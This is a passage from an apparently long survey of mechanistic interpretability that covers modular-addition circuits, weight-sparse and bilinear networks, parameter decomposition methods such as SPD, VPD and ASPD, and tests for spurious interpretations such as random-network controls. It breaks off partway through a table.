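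### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer fits all the frequencies well. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

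They accepted that the circuits could differ in detail. Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that the two kinds of attention lead to different circuits. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example clock and pizza networks. In both, the preactivations of hidden units that shared a frequency formed a flat disc, as they would if the network had added the two points together, rather than the circle that the clock algorithm would have produced. They also trained 703 networks of each type and found that the hidden units responded most strongly to similar pairs of inputs under both kinds of attention.

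However, the paper's own statistics show some differences between the networks. It compares them using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance between the two kinds of attention was only 0.03 for the inputs that activate each unit most, but 0.78 for one of the metrics that Zhong and colleagues designed to distinguish the algorithms. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the networks are very close under all metrics. Some hidden units in the ordinary-attention networks also carried a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. The evidence suggests that both kinds of network mostly add the two points, and that ordinary attention also contributes some multiplication.

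Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. At that level of detail, clock and pizza can be one algorithm. But the pizza description predicts that a one-circle network will fail on particular differences between a and b, and the more abstract description does not. A description that treats two networks as identical also cannot predict when the same intervention will affect them differently.

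Two systems can produce identical outputs through different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two systems of four units. In one, every unit reads the other three, while in the other, each unit after the first copies the one before it. The output has the same relationship to the input in both systems after two steps, but not after one or three. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first finding one.

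A good fit to a formula can also be misleading. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), clock-type waves explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and the pizza formulas explained 81% of the variance in artificial clock scores. Distance irrelevance was more informative. It was between 0.976 and 0.990 for all the paper's networks, which rules out the pizza algorithm as Zhong and colleagues defined it. These values do not prove that the networks use the clock algorithm, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high values in another type of network, which keeps the two points separate until the hidden layer.

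### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read instead of working out what an ordinary one does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them individually.

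Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on code. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

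The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One hidden unit responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's activation to the place where the model chooses the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a high average indicates a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the interpretation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers had not yet observed the failure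 when they predicted it.

For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

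In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in such models have a meaning outside these selected tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. One weight, for instance, mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

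They tested each rule by removing the weight and then restoring it only where the rule applied. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else accounted for at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero hidden-layer weights with a rule that passed.

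| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In dense models, most of the rules that seemed to work at first proved unreliable when tested on held-out text. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule that passes this test explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

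### Layers that multiply

A network can also become easier to analyse if its designer replaces ReLU. The weights of a ReLU layer do not directly show what it computes, because different units are active for different inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers of the form

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs, whatever the inputs are. Any weighted sum of the outputs has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that a researcher can calculate from the weights without running any data through the network. Doubling a row of W and halving the same row of V leaves Q unchanged, so it does not depend on this arbitrary choice of scale.

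The eigenvectors of Q split the calculation into simpler parts:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector v is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λ determines how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the result. If a layer computes x₁x₂, for example, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable patterns captured much of the structure in small test problems, image classifiers and language models. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones, so using them seems to reduce capability less than removing most of the weights does. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that weight decay and noise during training made the patterns easier to interpret.

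The matrix Q describes a layer's output exactly, but it does not show which inputs occur in practice. A pattern with a large eigenvalue has no effect if the data never contain it. As with image filters, the patterns are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where a researcher can display them as pictures. The algebra also gets more complicated with depth, because two consecutive bilinear layers produce products of four inputs.

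### From small networks to large ones

Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a large model, just as they can in a small one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) therefore regard complexity as the main obstacle to understanding large models. Researchers can still propose an algorithm, work out what it implies for the weights, remove the parts it depends on and predict new mistakes. The bracket circuit is an encouraging example because studying it in a sparse model revealed a weakness that dense models shared.

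Much of what made modular addition manageable does not carry over to language models. Nanda and colleagues knew the correct answer to every problem and could run their network on all 12,769 inputs, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000. Their network also had one task and one main circuit, and they acknowledge that even this took considerable manual work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

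Sparse and bilinear networks require special training, so these methods do not directly explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translate each model's activations into the other's. Their results are preliminary, and the explanation can be only as accurate as the translation. The low success rate for single weights in dense models suggests that these models spread their computations over many weights, so some researchers split the weight matrices into larger components and interpret those instead.

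## Splitting a network's parameters into components

Most single weights in a language model have no meaning of their own, while a whole weight matrix does too many things to describe briefly. Parameter decomposition splits a network into parts of intermediate size by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The method works on a network that has already been trained, so nobody has to train a special one with sparse weights.

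The simpler matrices, or pieces, usually have rank one. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers and the entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Multiplying it by an input x gives

(uvᵀ)x = u(v·x).

The piece reads one number from the input, v·x, and adds u, scaled by that number, to the output. Researchers therefore call v its read direction and u its write direction.

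A matrix can be split into a sum of rank-one pieces in many ways. Take the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which turns three inputs into two outputs. One decomposition has a piece for each row, and another has a piece for each column. Suppose only one of the three inputs is nonzero at a time. Each input then needs only one column piece, whereas the third input needs both row pieces. The column decomposition uses fewer pieces at a time, even though it has three in total, one more than the matrix has rows. Having more pieces than rows matters because networks seem to represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition.

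### Four aims

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, want a decomposition to have four properties:

1. The pieces sum to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few pieces as possible for any one input.
3. Removing the pieces that an input does not need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

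Without the first property, the pieces could describe a different network that gives the same outputs. Without the fourth, the whole network could count as a single piece needed for every input.

Under the third property, two pieces that cancel each other out both count as needed. Suppose one adds 3 to an output and the other subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

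### From APD to SPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It had three of the four aims, all but the requirement about removal in any combination. Braun and colleagues based these aims on the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of data is the shortest one.

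In APD, each component has as many parameters as the whole network, because a mechanism may extend over several layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many units in different layers. If one component contains this fact, removing it should change the output only for inputs where the network uses the fact. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It then keeps the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others.

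APD recovered the expected mechanisms in small test networks, but it was hard to use on anything larger. A thousand components take a thousand times as much memory as the network. The results also depended heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. In addition, gradients can poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. Its method, SPD, also replaced k with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each piece and each input. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. A second set of small networks learns to predict g during the decomposition.

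To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the piece stays intact. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the pieces and the predicted importances so that the output stays the same under these random ablations, while a penalty keeps the importances low.

One test network compressed five inputs into two hidden values, so its first weight matrix had five columns and two rows. SPD had 20 pieces available but used only five, which pointed in the same directions as the five columns (cosine similarity 1.000). With an extra matrix inserted that passed the two hidden values on unchanged, SPD found two pieces for that matrix. APD could not decompose this network correctly.

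Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units. APD had split the network's output matrix into 100 components, one for each function, whereas SPD found 50 pieces that were nearly always active together. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because of a badly chosen k. However, they were not sure beforehand which answer was right, so this is weaker evidence for SPD than the recovery of the five columns.

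Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier appearance of a special token and predict the token that followed it. SPD recovered the two steps this requires. The model first stores at each position which token came before it, and then at the last position looks up the token that followed the special token.

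Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Processing both sentences took 96 pieces. Suppressing a piece that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and hardly affected the sentence about Bryant. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for a famous golfer, so the piece seemed to carry the association only from Woods to golf. Because two sentences use so little of the model, the method could write new computations into the unused pieces. Christensen and Smith noticed this risk and reduced it by decomposing only some of the layers at each training step.

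### The loss terms of VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which keeps SPD's rank-one pieces and causal importances. VPD's loss has five terms, each multiplied by a coefficient that the researchers choose.

The first term concerns the sum of the pieces. For each weight matrix W, the leftover is

Δ = W − Σ uvᵀ,

and the loss includes the average of its squared entries. The pieces and the leftover together always equal W exactly. The leftover has an importance of zero on every input, so removing any amount of it should not matter either.

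The second term penalises importance by summing gᵖ over all the pieces and averaging over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty when p is 2, but 0.16 when p is 0.4. By the end of training, the penalty is therefore closer to a count of the pieces with nonzero importance.

The third term encourages simplicity. A rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs, for instance by doing one when v·x is large and positive and the other when it is large and negative. VPD therefore penalises each piece by

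s log₂(1 + s),

where s is its total gᵖ over a batch of text. A piece that 1,000 tokens need gets a penalty of 9,967. Two pieces that 500 tokens each need get 8,969 altogether, so the loss favours splitting the piece if its two jobs can be separated. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely because it worked in experiments, and they say that nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece is.

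The last two terms measure how much ablation changes the output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when each possible next token has the same probability under the original and ablated networks, and it grows as the probabilities move further apart. One term uses random ablations, as in SPD. The other uses adversarial ablations, found by a search that starts with some values of r and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the divergence. The search can reduce each piece only as far as its predicted importance allows. In decompositions trained without the adversarial term, such a search could make the predictions worse than random guessing.

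A separate transformer predicts the importances from the network's activations. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Unless something prevents it, a transformer this large could perform much of the language model's computation itself by choosing a suitable component for each input.

### A decomposition that explains nothing

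Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case of this problem. A decomposition could have one piece for each training input, made to produce the right output for that input when all the other pieces are off. Each of these pieces has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on every other. One more piece, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the total equal the network's weights. This decomposition reproduces each training output with a single piece, but it is just a lookup table. Making it requires looking inside the network only to calculate the last piece.

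A model with two weights shows how this works. Let the true model be 2x₁ + 3x₂, and let the training inputs be (1, 1) and (2, 1), which give 5 and 7. The invented pieces could be

The weights (5, 0) give 5 for the input (1, 1), since 5 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 5. The weights (0, 7) give 7 for the input (2, 1), since 0 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 7.

The extra piece, (−3, −4), brings the sum to the true weights, (2, 3). The model uses both x₁ and x₂ for each input, but someone who interpreted these pieces would conclude that it uses only x₁ for the first input and only x₂ for the second.

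The lookup table fails when unneeded pieces are partly or wholly on. For the input (1, 1), adding the piece (0, 7) raises the output from 5 to 12, while adding the extra piece instead lowers it to −2. With random ablations, the output is still 5 on average but is typically off by about 3. An adversarial search would find the combinations that make it wrong by 7, so the decomposition would have a high loss. The single piece (2, 3) gives the right output for both inputs on its own.

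This requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of individual inputs. If one set of pieces explains the first input and another set explains the second, the network with both sets on should still give the right output for both inputs. In the lookup table, however, turning on both invented pieces gives 12 and 17 instead of 5 and 7.

Feature splitting is a milder form of the problem. Methods that describe a network's activations as combinations of features often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones when allowed more features. A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas in lists and commas in dates. In the extreme case, each training input could have its own feature.

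### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to activations and back. Of the 38,912 pieces available, VPD used 9,972, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. For any one token, an average of 205 pieces had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those in use.

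The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts held-out text, measured by log-perplexity. The last column shows how far the original model was through training when it had the same loss.

| What is left on | Loss | Equivalent share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
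| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 means the typical probability given to the correct token falls from about 6.7% to 4.9%. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so the original model had already reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. Keeping random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces gives better predictions than removing them completely, so these pieces still do something useful together.

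Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. In one attention layer, for example, one piece is active on the word "it" and another on line breaks and the ends of texts. To measure this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several examples on which a piece was active and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD's pieces scored about as well as transcoders, which are wide replacement layers trained to imitate the original layers with few active units, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which contribute little to the predictions.

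The transcoders in this comparison learned to imitate each layer separately. Others learned to reproduce the model's final output, and some of these predicted text better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for. But many did so by compensating for one another's errors. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations were given activations containing such errors, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD's loss rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition tested. This is good evidence that VPD's pieces are closer to the original computation, since they always work inside the original architecture.

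To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, which included only pieces active at least once per million tokens. For transcoders, the number in use rose roughly in proportion to the number available.

They also compared small and large decompositions directly. Of the features in a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large. For VPD, 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest. The second comparison is less convincing than the first, because a piece with no close match also counts as not having split. Many of VPD's pieces probably have no close match, judging by the results of changing the random seed.

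When the same model was decomposed with different seeds, the average cosine similarity between a piece and its closest match in the other decomposition was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, but only 0.28 for whole pieces. Randomly initialised pieces scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 on the same measures. Transcoders trained layer by layer agreed much better, scoring 0.81 and 0.61 for the two types tested.

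Bushnaq and colleagues think that one network may have many equally good decompositions, and that agreement between seeds matters less than describing the computation accurately. But a claim about the model should not depend on an arbitrary choice in the analysis, such as the seed. The weights were identical each time, so if two decompositions divide them differently, a researcher who calls one piece a mechanism needs further evidence that this division is better than the other. The same difficulty arises when several rival circuits explain a behaviour equally well.

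An intervention can provide some of that evidence. In the third layer, the researchers found a piece that was active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked as predicted, although the same characters have many other uses in text.

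For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small adjustment to the same matrix to have the same effect. When trained on 947 examples, the adjustment had fewer side effects than the edit by hand. When trained on ten, it had fewer side effects in the surrounding text but more in the data as a whole. They say they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them, so this success does not show how often such edits would work.

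Finally, they traced how pieces in different layers influence one another. After the text "< u, v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. A set of 14 pieces was enough to predict the bracket when all the others were off. Removing two of the 14 from the original model lowered the probability to 0.046. Yet the 14 pieces failed completely under adversarial ablation, so they are only part of the computation. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, straight after the "u", a set that withstood adversarial ablation had 162 pieces.

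These diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the language model's output from a diagram. For modular addition, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues could write down the formula the network computes.

### How much ablation the pieces withstand

The adversarial search used only three steps for each batch during training. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition with more steps, its predictions became much worse:

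| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore much worse than one that has learned nothing, even though the search changed only pieces that were supposed to be unnecessary.

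The researchers accept that the decomposition is not robust enough, but they don't want it to withstand every possible ablation. Suppose the network does not need 100 of the pieces for a given input. Half of them add 0.1 to some output and the other half subtract 0.1, so together they have no effect. Random ablations of these pieces typically change the output by about 0.3, but a search that keeps every positive piece and removes every negative one changes it by 5. Most people would still say that the network does not use these pieces for this input. The researchers' tests made it harder to tailor ablations in this way by applying the same choice of ablations to 128 texts at once.

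Nobody knows how much robustness to ablation a decomposition needs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it should withstand the ablations people are likely to want in practice, such as removing everything the model has learned about biology. This standard is sensible for editing a model but less satisfactory for explaining one, because the argument against the lookup table relied on unneeded pieces being harmless in any combination. VPD excludes a complete lookup table, and the steady number of pieces suggests that it avoids the most obvious kind of splitting, but the results after 160 steps do not rule out subtler errors.

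### Mechanisms that are always active

VPD tells mechanisms apart mainly by when the network needs them, which may not work for mechanisms needed on nearly every token. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves two numbers unchanged, can be split into two rank-one pieces that each handle one number, or into two that handle the numbers' sum and difference. If every input needs both pieces, the two decompositions use the same number of pieces and withstand the same ablations, so none of VPD's five loss terms favours one over the other.

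In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues reply that the choice does not matter when the pieces are always active together. Only the sum of the pieces then has a meaning, so a researcher should treat them as one larger component. In their 2026 paper, they also assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could divide it into parts.

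The reply works when the pieces form a single mechanism, but not when a network has two different mechanisms that are both always active, because the method could then mix them in any proportion. A piece can be almost always active and still have a clear role. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that were active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The weights suggested that together they make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the first piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other piece of the same matrix had little effect. The evidence for the role came from removing pieces, since their activity would have fitted many other roles equally well.

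### Decomposing larger models

The 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai introduce a method for much larger models, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). VPD learns from the model's final output, which is many layers away from most of the weights in a deep network. ASPD instead requires the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from:

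ŷ = Σ g(v·x)u,

where g is 1 if a piece is on and 0 if it is off. At the same time, ASPD describes the model's activations as a combination of features, few of which are active for any one token. Each feature also switches one piece on or off. This gives every piece a feature that can help to explain it.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one weight matrix from each of three models. They used the intruder test, in which random guessing scores 0.20. They adapted the transcoder in the table to produce rank-one pieces.

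| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Adapted transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances below 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with ASPD's local loss, ignoring importances below 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, VPD's pieces scored no better than chance on interpretability. They also overlapped heavily, with different pieces tending to be active on the same tokens. This is a serious problem for VPD, but it does not prove the method cannot work on larger models. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss coefficients for all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say a new model usually requires new ones. Cao and colleagues did try adjusting the penalty automatically, but this did not help. The distant learning signal seems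 to be part of the problem, since a local one raised the scores on both larger models above chance (last row of the table).

ASPD's pieces also allowed much more precise edits than VPD's. The researchers trained a separate set of features on each matrix's output, chose one feature, and deleted the pieces that seemed to affect it most. With ASPD on Qwen-3-8B, the chosen feature then accounted for 5.3% of the total change in all features, 6.7 times as much as when they deleted random pieces. With VPD, it accounted for 2.0%, slightly less than with random pieces. Even with ASPD, about 95% of the change was in other features.

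Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. They examined how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that some parts of the model detect the repeated name and others steer the answer away from it. ASPD produced pieces that matched several of these steps. Deleting one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid "John". The researchers already knew which steps to look for, so this is a better test of ASPD's ability to describe a known mechanism than of its ability to discover a new one.

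ASPD achieves these results without two of VPD's requirements. Its pieces do not have to sum to the weights, and its loss does not require unneeded pieces to be harmless when they are on. The lookup table for 2x₁ + 3x₂ would satisfy ASPD's local loss perfectly, because the switches always turn off the pieces that don't match the input. A real ASPD decomposition has far fewer pieces than training tokens, so it cannot give each token its own piece, but it could still split one mechanism into many narrow pieces.

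Dropping the first requirement also affects edits, because subtracting a piece from a matrix removes part of the matrix only if the piece was part of it. In the lookup table, subtracting (5, 0) from the true weights leaves (−3, 3). The output for (1, 1) drops from 5 to 0, as if the edit had deleted the answer to that input, but the output for (2, 1) also changes, from 7 to −3, although that input supposedly did not need the piece.

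Cao and colleagues left out the two requirements because experiments with them gave mixed or poor results. Adding random ablations to the adapted transcoder's training lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Removing the ablation losses from VPD with the local loss slightly raised its score on the two larger models, but made its edits less precise on all three. They did not test the requirements on ASPD itself, which they say would take considerable work. They still think the ablation loss has important advantages, including protection against feature splitting.

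The intruder test cannot establish whether ASPD's pieces are real parts of the computation, because a narrow piece that exists only in the decomposition can be very easy to label. A high score is evidence that a piece is active on a recognisable kind of text. To get evidence that the model computes with that piece, a researcher also has to change the model's own weights and check the effect on other inputs, as Cao and colleagues did for a few pieces.

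## Spurious interpretations and how to test for them

A spurious interpretation looks well supported but does not describe the mechanism it names. With a small network, a researcher can read every weight, run every input and change any activation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this access makes spurious interpretations easy to rule out, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

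### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and gets every case right. They looked for explanations in two ways, both of which researchers also use on larger models.

The first way starts with a circuit. They tried every possible combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. An interpretation passed if the gates agreed with the activations throughout the circuit. The circuits had an average of 535.8 passing interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

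The second way starts with an algorithm. For example, XOR is the same as "A or B, but not both", so the network might compute "A or B" in one place and "both" in another. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, such as (0, 0), but replace the activations that supposedly represent "A or B" with those from another input, such as (1, 0). The algorithm then has a 1 for "A or B" and a 0 for "both", so the network should output 1. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching their steps to the network's units that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

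Some of the explanations listed for another XOR network of the same size help to explain the large numbers. One of its units has three levels of activation. If activations above 0.777 count as 1, the unit means "not both inputs are 1". If only those above 0.987 do, it means "exactly one input is 1". The output unit is ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose it receives P, which is 0 only when exactly one input is 1, and Q, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Its gate could be "not P" or "Q and not P", which differ only when P and Q are both 0, and that never happens.

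Two of the algorithms that passed in this network use the same two units and differ only in which range of activations counts as 1, so the totals exaggerate how many substantially different explanations there are. Relabelling activations cannot account for the 85 circuits, though, because they contain different units or connections.

Larger networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. The true numbers of circuit explanations are higher, because Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm.

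Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each gate. Beyond four gates, the number did not clearly change. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them.

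Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models, but they found the same problem in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with the usual methods. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 locations contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level.

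*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. A network with random weights is a convenient example of such a system because it has not learned anything. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks using probes, methods that score input importance, and searches for circuits or algorithms.

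The paper gives an example in which BERT, with its weights replaced by random ones, was run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Many summaries of its activations were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers preserve some information about the words they receive. A sentence with "awful" produces different activations from one with "wonderful", even if the network has never learned what either word means.

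Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In the main experiments, the list of features was 64 times as long as the list of activations, and 32 features were active at a time.

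For each autoencoder, the researchers picked 100 features at random and had a language model explain what each one responded to. They then tested whether the explanation helped a language model recognise the words on which the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, and in the largest model they overlapped. In the smallest models, the scores were noticeably lower for random weights. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each word was replaced by fresh random noise every time it appeared.

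The explanations of the random models may have been correct, since their features tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, which is easy to describe accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words. A high score is therefore evidence that a feature's description is correct, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

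In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. For example, they set the direction of every feature, or the weights that determine when each feature is active, to random values and kept those values fixed during training. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of targeted edits to the model.

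One of the restricted versions was only partly random, because training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8. At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length comes from training, so a good score is less surprising. The results are still a strong reason not to treat these tests as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

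### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four reasons why an interpretation can fail, which need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
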